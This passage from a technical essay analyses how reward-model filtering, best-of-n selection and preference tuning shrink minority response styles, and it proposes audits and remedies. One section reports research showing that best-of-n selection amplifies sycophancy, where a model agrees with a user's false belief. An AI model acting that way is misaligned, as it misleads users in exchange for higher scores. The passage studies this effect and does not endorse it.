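| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

All six correlations were lower in both subsets. *Artificial Hivemind* attributes this to training on comparisons with clear winners, which leaves reward models poorly prepared for answers that are about equally good. A filter might then keep one answer and discard another that people like just as much.

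Some of the fall would happen with any imperfect measure. Removing the pairs with clear winners leaves human judgements that differ less, and smaller differences are harder to predict. If the spread of those judgements fell to 60% of the original, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.25, even if the reward model's errors stayed the same size. The table therefore can't establish that reward models are especially bad at judging contested answers.

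The low correlations for all pairs are more worrying. Only one of the six reward models exceeded 0.25. The researchers also tried perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. On these questions, low perplexity tracked people's choices better than five of the six reward models did, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.46 across the language models tested. But selecting for low perplexity would be a bad way to protect an unusual style, because it favors predictable text.

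A reward model can do well on other tests and still fail this one. In the CARB benchmark, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a reward model has to find the one culturally appropriate answer among four. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 73%, the best result among models that output only a number. It also showed no significant overall difference between dialects in Yang's test. But its correlation with the Infinity-Chat raters was only 0.17. Unlike CARB's questions, a question about taste may have several good answers.

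The Infinity-Chat ratings show that people disagree, but they don't identify a minority that consistently wants something different. If a tenth of raters liked style B, an item with 25 ratings would have only two or three from that group. A developer would have to follow the same raters across many items and ask them about their preferences to find out whether such a minority exists.

### Auditing the filter

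An audit compares answers that differ in style and as little else as possible. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. Collect prompts from real users, covering every task the filter will handle.
2. Ask people who like each style to write an answer in it, with the same content in both versions.
3. Ask other readers whether the two versions are equally accurate and well written, and revise or remove pairs that aren't.
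4. Score both answers after the same prompt. For a dialect, repeat this with the prompt in each variety.
5. Ask people from each user group which answer they prefer.
6. For each task, calculate how many answers in each style pass the cutoff, and how often the reward model agrees with each group.

Automatic measures can't replace the readers in the third step. Yang used a language model to measure how similar texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Tweets in AAL and their human-written standard versions averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But standard text with 5% of its characters randomly replaced scored even higher, at 0.956. So a high score can rule out a completely different message, but it can't show that a text reads naturally.

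A developer can test a reward model with deliberately misspelled text, as Yang did to check whether language models treated dialect as noise. If a few typing errors lower the score of a mainstream answer as much as switching to dialect does, the reward model may be reacting to unfamiliar spelling. For conversational answers, the natural control is a structured answer of the same length, which shows whether the score depends on tone or just on length.

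Agreement has to be calculated separately for each group. In the running example, a reward model that always ranks A above B agrees with 57.5% of the majority's choices and 40% of the minority's. Its overall agreement is 55.75%, compared with 44.25% for the reverse ranking, even though a coin toss would match the minority's choices more often than this model does.

The audit needs only about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference equal to 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences. Each task needs its own sample, so four tasks would take about 800 pairs. Detecting differences in agreement between groups takes more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 75% and 71% agreement, the audit needs about 1,900 comparisons from each group if the groups judge different pairs.

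A test is worth this effort only if its results predict what happens when the developer uses the reward model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked this for CARB by training one language model separately with each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the resulting models did on tests of cultural knowledge and appropriateness. Scores on M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench translated into other languages, explained less than 10%.

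Machine translation is only one possible reason for this difference. M-RewardBench measures general abilities, while CARB was designed to measure cultural awareness. CARB also includes prompts that GPT-4o translated and people corrected. The result mainly supports testing the reward model on the quality that matters to the developer, using material that people have checked.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as wording or an explicit mention of a culture, than on cultural content. An audit should therefore include some answers with the right manner but the wrong content. If a friendly answer with a serious mistake scores above a plain, correct one, the developer can't fix the problem just by adding points for friendliness.

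### Giving a group its own score

If the audit shows that groups want different answers, the developer can train a reward model for each group. In the running example, a model trained only on the minority's comparisons would rank B above A. The filter could then use the minority's model for people who have chosen conversational answers and the majority's model for everyone else.

Training a separate model from scratch wastes most of the data, because both groups want answers that are correct, relevant and safe. A cheaper method keeps the pooled model and adds a correction for style:

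group score = pooled score + w × (1 if the answer is in style B, otherwise 0).

The pooled model puts A ahead by 0.23, and the minority's choices put B ahead by 0.41. The correction w for the minority is therefore about 0.64. With 100 minority comparisons, the standard error of the 0.41 gap is about 0.20, just small enough to show that the group prefers B. The developer could add more terms for length or tone if the two vary separately across the candidates.

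This correction treats all B answers alike, so it can't account for a minority that likes friendly explanations of a mortgage but wants short answers about medicine. Accounting for that difference requires either separate corrections for each task or a full model for the group, and both need more of the group's ratings. The pooled model may also be worse at judging quality within style B, as the reward models in Mire and colleagues' study were with translated AAL. Adding the same number of points to every B answer wouldn't fix this, because their order would stay the same and a bad answer could still score higher than a good one.

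Groups with little data are likely to get the least reliable scores. On CARB, reward models did better, and differed less from one another, in languages with more available text. A developer who uses a separate reward model for each group should therefore test each model on held-out comparisons from that group. If a group's model does no better than the pooled model, it needs more training data before the developer uses it as a filter.

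Another option is a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement instead of only producing a number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals, a method that trains such a model to write criteria suited to a culture before it chooses an answer. They report that this improved the model's judgements and made it less dependent on surface features. People from the group can also check the written criteria. But the model may not follow the criteria it writes, even when they are sensible, and criteria for a whole culture can become a stereotype. The developer still has to compare the model's choices with those of real people.

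Group scores also create a risk if an answer needs to pass only one of them. If a harmful answer has a 2% chance of passing each of five reward models, and their errors are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of passing at least one. A developer can avoid this by requiring every answer to pass the same safety and accuracy tests, and using the group scores only to choose among the answers that pass.

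### Using the score as a minimum standard

A developer who can't train separate models can use the pooled one to remove clearly bad answers, rather than keep only the highest scorers, and then choose among the rest for variety. With the cutoff one standard deviation below A's average, as in the earlier table, B makes up 17% of the remaining answers instead of 9.5%. The developer can then take the best answers within each style, so that the penalty on B's average doesn't affect the choice.

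Keeping the best answer in a minority style usually lowers quality only slightly. Suppose a prompt has 80 answers in style A and 20 in style B. On average, the highest-scoring B answer will be about 1.37 standard deviations above the mean A score, higher than about 91% of the A answers. A filter that kept only the top few of the 100 would probably discard it.

A single minimum score can be unfair if the reward model scores good B answers lower than equally good A answers. Keeping the same percentage of each style would preserve B's 20% share, but it assumes that both styles have the same proportion of good answers. A better method is to have people rate a sample from each style and set each style's minimum score at the point where readers who like that style find the answers acceptable. The two minimum scores may differ, but they represent the same standard of quality.

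The developer should also send some rejected answers to the trials. With the stricter cutoff in the original example, the filter rejects about 1,866 of the 2,000 B answers. A random 5% sample would give a panel of minority raters 93 answers to rate. With one independent rating per answer, the 95% Hoeffding interval for the group's approval rate extends about 14 percentage points either side of the observed rate. If the panel likes the rejected answers about as much as the B answers that passed, the filter is removing answers that these users would have wanted.

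## Choosing n and the rejection point in best-of-n

Best-of-n selection keeps one answer out of n, so a score gap that would only make a style less common under an ordinary cutoff can almost eliminate it. The developer controls this effect by choosing n and, if the system stops weak answers early, by choosing when it stops them.

### What happens as n grows

Suppose the reward model scores every answer in style B below every answer in style A. B can then win only when all n samples are in B, which happens with probability pⁿ if each sample has probability p of being in B. If B makes up 20% of samples, it wins 0.16% of the time at n = 4. Even if it makes up 80% of samples, it wins only 2.8% of the time at n = 16. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a gap of 0.01 points between the styles excludes B as thoroughly as a gap of ten points.

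In practice the scores of two styles usually overlap. In the filter example from the previous section, B makes up 20% of the candidates, and its average score is half a standard deviation below A's. The table shows how often B wins in that case, and how often it would win if its scores were also 1.5 times as spread out as A's.

| n | B always scores lower | B's average is lower, same spread | B's average is lower, wider spread |
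|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 13% | 17% |
| 16 | Almost 0 | 9% | 24% |
| 128 | Almost 0 | 6% | 45% |
| 1,024 | Almost 0 | 4% | 74% |

In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) put practical values of n between 4 and 128, but note that matching the best preference tuning may take an n of 1,000 or more.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of n. If U is the share of the model's ordinary answers that score no higher than a given answer, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by nUⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. B's share of the winners therefore depends far more on how many B answers score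 near the top than on how the typical B answer scores.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) proves that if two groups of answers have normally distributed scores, the highest-scoring answer almost always comes from the group with the wider spread once n is large enough. The averages decide the outcome only when n is small or the spreads are equal. The paper compares correct and incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a wider spread, so accuracy sometimes rose with n and then fell. The paper leaves open-ended tasks to future work, but the proof would apply to any two groups of answers with normally distributed scores, including two styles.

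A wide spread protects B poorly. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead a search for the highest score, because the search favours answers that the model overrates. At n = 1,024, B might often win with answers that its own users dislike.

Longer responses may have a narrower spread of reward scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified reward that averages over the parts of a response. Under this reward, long responses score close to the average, and the n needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with length. If style B's answers were four times as long as style A's, B's scores would have half the spread, and B would win only about 3% of 16-way selections even with the same average score as A. Real reward models don't just average over parts of the text, so a developer should measure the spread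 of each style rather than infer it from length.

### Bold text, lists and flattery

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how best-of-n changes formatting. They trained one reward model on data after removing every response with bold text or lists, and another on the same data plus pairs of responses that were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. These pairs were about 2% of the original data, but the second model preferred the bold version of a response 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time.

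The researchers then had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write n answers to each prompt and kept the one the biased model scored highest. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the added pairs, although it preferred the bold version only 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%.

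Plain answers became less common but did not disappear. Answers to the same prompt differ in much more than formatting, so the scores of plain and bold answers overlap even when the reward model strongly favors bold text. Some prompts probably also produce bold text in every answer or in none, so best-of-n cannot change how often it appears for those prompts.

The planted bias was no stronger than those of preference models in use at the time. Of six open preference models that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested, four preferred the version with bold text in at least 95% of pairs. One model preferred the version with emojis in 97% of pairs, while another did so in only 15%. Best-of-n could therefore favor or penalize a chatty style, depending on which model scored the responses.

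In a newer experiment on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict the direction of the change. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

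They then applied best-of-n to answers from a different model. Sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the others. This supports the mechanism but doesn't measure the loss of a minority style, because sycophancy isn't one. A developer could use the same method for styles, comparing their average scores on each kind of prompt before choosing n. B's overall share might stay the same even if it became more common in answers to personal questions and disappeared from answers to technical ones.

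### Stopping answers before they are finished

Generating hundreds of complete answers is expensive, and most of them lose. Sun and colleagues' method, speculative rejection, stops the unpromising ones early:

1. Start a very large batch of answers to the same prompt, perhaps 5,000.
2. Generate text until the processor is about to run out of memory.
3. Score every partial answer with the reward model. An answer that has already ended gets its full score.
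4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction, called the rejection rate.
5. Continue the others, and repeat the scoring and rejection whenever memory runs short again.
6. Return the completed answer with the highest score.

The method resembles successive halving, with words of text in place of user ratings. On a single graphics processor, it reached scores that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to match in a similar amount of time. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, speculative rejection beat best-of-120 an average of 66% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-3,840.

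These savings depend on partial scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 answers to one prompt after 256 tokens and again at the end, and found that the two scores were clearly correlated. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result, but a real system doesn't know the winner's partial score in advance and has to guess the threshold.

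Sun and colleagues warn that developers normally train reward models on complete responses, and that a response may continue in an unexpected way. They also expect the correlation to vary between prompts. As a remedy, they suggest reward models that learn to predict the final score from an unfinished response.

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematical reasoning in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*. Their system starts several versions of each reasoning step and scores them after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens. It finishes only the best ones, then writes several versions of the next step from each. On three sets of maths problems, this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy. Scores after 32 tokens correlated with the scores of the complete steps at about 0.78, and scores after 64 tokens at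 above 0.9.

They also prove a limit on the chance of rejecting the best of N candidates. It is at most

(N − 1) e^(−Δ²/4σ²),

where Δ is the smallest expected gap between the partial score of the best candidate and that of any other, and σ measures the noise. The limit is useful only when the gap is several times the noise. With 16 candidates it is 27% if Δ is 4σ, and 0.2% if Δ is 6σ. The proof also assumes that expected partial scores are in the same order as expected final scores. If a style starts badly and finishes well, that assumption fails and the proof offers it no protection.

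### Styles that start slowly

A conversational answer (style B) might open with a question, a story or some background and reach its advice three paragraphs later, while a structured answer gives advice in its first bullet point. If the reward model scores both after 100 tokens, the structured answer already contains advice and the conversational one may not. Style B may therefore be at greater risk from early rejection than from ordinary best-of-n.

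This is an inference, since neither Sun and colleagues nor Cheshmi and colleagues compared how often their methods reject different styles, and their averages could hide a large difference. It may also be wrong for some reward models, because a warm opening could score well on its own. In Sun and colleagues' example, a user asks how to rob a bank account. The answer that refuses already scores higher than the others after the opening words, and its lead is larger by the end.

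Early rejection is also a concern for longer answers, because their partial scores may predict their final scores less well. Cheshmi and colleagues use a simple model in which each token adds an independent random amount to the score. The correlation between partial and final scores is then √(τ/L), where τ is the number of tokens so far and L is the full length. After 256 tokens, the correlation would be 0.92 for answers of 300 tokens but only 0.51 for answers of 1,000 tokens. The model assumes that each token contributes equally on average, so it may overstate the correlation for answers whose value comes mostly at the end. Longer answers also go through more rounds of rejection, while short ones may finish before the first.

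Suppose a batch of 1,000 answers has 800 in style A and 200 in style B, and complete answers in the two styles score equally well. The best complete answer is then in style B 20% of the time. Suppose also that B's partial answers score one standard deviation lower on average than A's, and that partial and final scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each style.

| Answers kept at this point | B's share of those kept | Chance of keeping the best answer if it is in A | Chance of keeping the best answer if it is in B |
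|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 98% | 82% |
| One eighth | 3% | 75% | 32% |

The harsher cut usually removes even the best B answer. The gentler cut removes most B answers but usually keeps the best one, because good B answers tend to start better than the others.

A developer can test for this by letting some batches run to the end and checking which answers the rule would have stopped. If the rule would have stopped the eventual winner much more often when the winner was in B, the rejection point is too early for that style. The test uses the computation that early rejection would have saved, but only on those batches.

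### What each remedy costs

The next table uses the earlier example, in which B makes up 20% of samples and scores half a standard deviation lower, with the same spread. The gain is the average improvement in score over an unselected answer, in standard deviations.

| Selection rule | Answers generated | B's share of final answers | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 20% | 0 |
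| First answer above a minimum | 1.2 on average | 17% | 0.3 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 13% | 1.0 |
| Soft best-of-n | 128 | 13% | 1.0 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 9% | 1.8 |

Reducing n is the simplest remedy, and it saves money. It also lowers the score, though *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that additional answers bring diminishing returns. In this example, going from 4 answers to 16 raises the score by about 0.7 standard deviations, and another increase of similar size takes more than 80 further answers.

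Soft best-of-n picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is its score. A small λ makes the rule behave like ordinary best-of-n, and a large one makes it choose almost at random. The table uses a λ of one standard deviation. The result is nearly the same as for best-of-4 but takes 32 times as much computation to generate, so soft selection is a poor way to protect B when the scores overlap this much. It helps more when B always scores slightly lower. Ordinary best-of-n would then choose B only if every sample were in B, while soft selection would still sometimes choose it. Soft selection also sometimes returns a bad answer when a better one is available.

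A system can also stop generating answers once it has a good enough one. Ordinary comparisons show only which answer is better, not whether it is acceptable, so *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) proposes letting raters reject every answer they see. A reward model trained on these choices gives acceptable answers a score above zero. Their system generates 16 answers, checks whether the best one passes, and generates another 16 only if it doesn't.

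With a threshold of zero, this was 22% faster than generating all 32 answers and recognised the same share of acceptable answers, 95.4%. With a stricter threshold, the system accepted 63 unacceptable answers instead of 210, but it recognised only 65.7% of the acceptable ones. The experiment used a very small language model that wrote film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters, so the figures may not carry over to a chatbot.

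Rho and Lee's rule would do little for B, because it still returns the highest scorer from at least 16 answers. Checking answers one at a time and returning the first that meets a minimum score would help B much more, as the table shows for a minimum of one standard deviation below A's average. This method gives up most of the gain in score, which may be reasonable for casual conversation but not for medical advice. A strict minimum would also bring back the original problem, since more B answers than A answers would fall below it.

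Coarse scores have a similar effect. If a judge gives several answers the same top mark and the system picks among them at random, B's chance of being picked equals its share of the tied answers. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge ties all four, so a random pick averages about 0.74. A developer could accept ties between answers that differ only in style, but should use a finer test for accuracy.

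Replacing the reward model with a vote among the answers would make the loss of minority styles worse. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) groups answers by meaning and returns one from the largest group. The paper warns that this systematically discards minority views on questions where reasonable people differ. If the groups separated styles A and B, B would hold a majority in only about 0.15% of sets of 16 answers.

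Early rejection needs its own remedy because stopped answers never reach the final selection. Waiting longer or stopping fewer answers gives slow starters more time. Sun and colleagues found that a lower rejection rate also led to higher final scores, but slightly slower responses. Another option is to reject the same fraction of each style, which keeps B at 20% of the batch whatever its partial scores. The system then has to know the style of an unfinished answer, which is easy if the prompt asked for that style. It will also finish some B answers that score lower than A answers it has stopped, which wastes some computation.

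The most reliable protection is to reserve a place for the best answer in each style. A set of 16 samples nearly always includes a B answer, and the developer can request one when it is missing. In the example, the best B answer scores about 1.4 standard deviations below the overall winner on average, partly because it has only about three competitors in its style. Generating more B answers would narrow the gap. The rest of the gap may reflect the majority's taste rather than a difference in quality.

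Choosing responses for variety alone can let in bad ones. *DIVE* (2025), a method for selecting training examples, first picked the most varied set of responses, and the trained model became less accurate. The researchers suspected low-quality outliers and filtered them out before selecting for variety. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) generates a large batch and keeps a small, varied subset. This uses no less computation than ordinary sampling, but it can save money when experts have to check each answer.

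Reserving a place for a minority style suits a trial, where raters can compare several finalists. A chatbot that shows only one answer also needs a way to match styles to users, such as the setting described earlier.

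## Training on the winners

A filter or a best-of-n rule changes which answers users see but not the model, so style B returns to its old rate if the developer switches the filter or rule off. Training on the selected answers changes the model, so B becomes rarer even without a filter, and the next round of selection starts from that lower rate.

### Filtering in rounds

The simplest way to train on winners is rejection sampling fine-tuning. The developer samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the ones that pass a filter, and trains the model to reproduce them through supervised fine-tuning. The developer then repeats the process with the tuned model.

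In the filter example, 15.9% of A answers and 6.7% of B answers passed a cutoff one standard deviation above A's average. Each round therefore multiplies B's odds (its share divided by A's) by 6.7/15.9, or about 0.42. The last column of the table gives the number of independent samples a developer needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one B answer.

| Rounds of filtering and training | B's share of answers | Samples needed |
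|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 70 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 162 |

This assumes that the gap between the styles stays the same and that the cutoff rises with A's average. B nearly disappears after three rounds even though raters chose it in 44% of comparisons.

Developers often need several rounds because the model learns only from successful answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that the model gets no signal about why the discarded answers were bad, so it improves slowly. According to the paper, the method's most important problem is collapse onto the patterns the scorer rates highest. More rounds make this collapse more likely.

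*MusaCoder* (2026) describes training a model to write code for graphics processors. The developers first kept only the best verified program for each prompt, but the model's samples became less varied. They switched to a filter that preserves diversity, because the next stage of training needed a variety of programs to learn from.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) changes the sampling instead of the filter. It argues that training on independent samples reinforces the strategies a model already tends to use, so its method prompts the model for solutions that take different approaches. On difficult coding problems, this more than tripled the base model's chance of solving a new problem within eight attempts, while independent sampling brought little improvement even with 16 times as many samples. Both projects could test whether a program worked, which makes it easier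 to keep an unusual answer without keeping a bad one, but there is no such test for a conversational answer about a mortgage.

### Does fine-tuning copy the mix it sees?

The calculation above also assumes that the tuned model writes B exactly as often as B appears in its training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested a similar assumption. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 2 means they match twice as often as people's do.

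The researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before training, three of the models gave answers that varied too little, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

They repeated the test on human solutions to programming problems, measuring variety by how similar pairs of programs were in structure. Two of the models started out less varied than the human programmers and two started out more varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't inherently make a model less varied, and with enough data it can correct either too little variety or too much.

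Small datasets are riskier. The one model that began near the human level on the surveys got worse at first, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred answers could accidentally narrow the model even if the answers are a fair sample.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two matching rates can differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. So as the model gets closer to the human distribution it learns from, its variety must approach the human level.

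A model can show as much variety as people do without giving each answer as often as they do. If 90% of people choose one answer and 10% choose the other, two random people agree 82% of the time. If a model reverses those shares, two of its sampled answers also agree 82% of the time. Matching the human level of variety is therefore weak evidence that the right styles survived.

The filter therefore causes most of the loss of style B. If 9.5% of the surviving responses are in style B, well-run fine-tuning produces a model that writes in that style about 9.5% of the time.

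### Keeping the share steady between rounds

The developer can restore the original mix by giving the surviving B answers more weight. In the filter example, counting each one about 2.4 times brings B back to 20% of the training data. If too few B answers survive for the model to learn the style, the developer can lower B's cutoff or generate more B answers.

Mixing in unfiltered data also helps. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that data from a fixed reference distribution help to stabilise a loop of generating, selecting and retraining. Suppose 30% of each round's training data come from an unfiltered set in which B has its original 20% share. B's share then levels off at about 9% instead of falling towards zero.

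A third option is to select with more than one score. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that repeated selection by a single reward eventually concentrates a model on the highest-scoring outputs. It then examines whether the model can keep several kinds of output when selection switches at random between two rewards.

In the running example, the second reward seems to need a substantial share of the selections. Suppose the developer picks some of each round's training answers with the minority's own reward model, which puts B ahead by 0.41. With the same spread of scores and a cutoff one standard deviation above B's average, selecting with that model multiplies B's odds by about 5.3. B survives in the long run only if more than about 12% of the training answers are selected this way. A developer who gave the minority's model 10% of the selections,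 to match the group's share of users, would still slowly lose B. At 20%, B would settle at about 16% of answers.

### How preference tuning enlarges a majority

RLHF and DPO can cause the same loss of minority response styles in one stage that filtering causes over many. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows why with a short derivation.

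Suppose raters prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability p. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices perfectly satisfies

p = e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′))).

RLHF then looks for a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible answer, that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before tuning, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new policy to it. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since e^(r(y)) is proportional to p, the tuned policy is

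π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β).

DPO has the same solution. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' preference to a power between 10 and 100.

If the reference model writes both answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 they become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the tuned model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. A 55/45 split among raters becomes about 88/12 in the model's answers.

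In the running example, A wins 55.75% of comparisons. If B makes up 20% of the reference model's answers, tuning at β = 0.1 reduces its share to 2.4%, nearly as low as after three rounds of filtering. At β = 0.01, B's share under the formula is about one answer in 43 billion.

These figures treat each style as a single answer with a single score, but they also hold if scores vary normally within each style, provided the spread is the same. A slightly wider spread can matter a lot, as it did in best-of-n selection. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.46, making B's spread a tenth wider would bring its share at β = 0.1 back to nearly 19%. That isn't a reason to expect B to survive, because the result depends on answers more than four standard deviations above average, which a real model hardly ever writes.

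The formula also describes the best possible policy under the objective, and real training usually stops before reaching it. It is best read as a guide to which way and how hard tuning pushes a model. Experiments are needed to find out how far a given model moves.

### Separating variety from loyalty to the old model

The KL penalty has two parts. One is cross-entropy, which is high when the tuned model writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. The other is entropy, which is high when the tuned model spreads its probability over many answers. RLHF subtracts β times the first from the reward and adds β times the second. Lowering β to let the model improve on the reference therefore also weakens the only term that rewards variety.

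Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own weight, α. The best policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Raising α flattens the distribution, much like raising the temperature, but acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. The most popular answer stays the most likely. In the running example with β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increases B's share from 2.4% to about 14%. An 80/20 split between equally common answers would still become 99.9/0.1, so a modest increase helps mainly when preferences are close.

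The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO version kept using the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. A sampling temperature of 1.4 made its stories more varied but also filled some of them with non-words. Soft Preference Learning increased variety with much less damage. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, it gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature.

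Variety was also a disadvantage on easy and medium maths problems, where ordinary DPO did best. Soft Preference Learning did better on hard problems when the model had many attempts, beating DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems with 128 samples. But a chatbot user normally sees only one answer, and in that case concentrating on the likeliest good answer works best.

At α = 1, the theory gives each answer a probability proportional to the raters' preference for it, apart from some influence of the reference model, which seems fair to minorities. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high α and was best at intermediate values. They suggest noise as one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and earlier researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. When disagreement is error, favouring the majority removes mistakes,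 as taking a vote would.

Much of a style's support can be noise. In the running example, B wins 44% of comparisons, but 26 of those percentage points come from raters who approved of both answers or of neither and picked at random. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model would write B about 41% of the time for everyone, although only a tenth of users prefer it. Overall approval would fall from 0.685 to about 0.64. Changing α can't separate a consistent minority from many random picks, because the two look the same in the comparisons alone.

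### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Few developers publish the intermediate versions of a model, so outsiders can rarely tell which stage of training narrowed the range of its answers. The research institute Ai2 did publish them for Olmo 3, a family of open models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

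Two of the model lines, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages. Think, which reasons at length before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct, which answers directly, learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

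| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

DPO removed little variety from Think, probably because fine-tuning on two teachers had already removed most of it. DPO removed much more from Instruct, which still had more variety after fine-tuning. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning brings a model towards the variety in its data, and with Slocum and colleagues' account of what preference tuning does next. A developer who tested only the DPO stage of Think would wrongly conclude that DPO is harmless.

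The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think version, which had already narrowed, and its examples also left out the reasoning. Still, on the typical task, Instruct regained about 40% of the variety that Think had lost, so fine-tuning on broader data can bring some of it back.

Broader data affected how variety declined more than how much remained at the end. The two lines finished with almost the same amount of variety, with Instruct slightly lower. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more varied sources can slow the loss but may not raise the final level, and that raising it probably requires a different training objective.

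Variety fell more than average on prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values and controversies. It fell by 78% in Think and, based on its scores, by the same amount in Instruct. People legitimately disagree on these questions, so a narrower range of answers is more likely to exclude something that a group of users wanted.

Turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore the variety of its answers on PRISM, where the score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. Scores rose on the three summarisation tasks, but the summaries also got much worse. For values at least, the narrowing is in the trained model and not in its reasoning before answering.

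### What the lost variety contained

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. If a model gets a sum wrong in ten different ways and training teaches it the right answer, its outputs become less varied without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers, on six tasks where a program can check them.

The results depended heavily on the task. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% of the lost variety remained when only correct answers were counted, so nearly all of the loss was in wrong answers. On another set the share was 38%, and on maths problems it was between 57% and 64%. On a test of following instructions about format and wording, it was 83%. This last task is the closest to response style, because many different answers can satisfy the same instruction.

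Variety can also fall while automated judges like the results better. On creative writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero, another line, which skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, kept nearly all the variety in its stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

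The base model is a weak baseline because it has learned to continue text rather than follow requests. A 97% win rate against it shows that post-training made the stories much better, but not that the narrowing was necessary for this or that readers with unusual tastes benefited. A developer would learn more by comparing two tuned models of similar quality, one more varied than the other.

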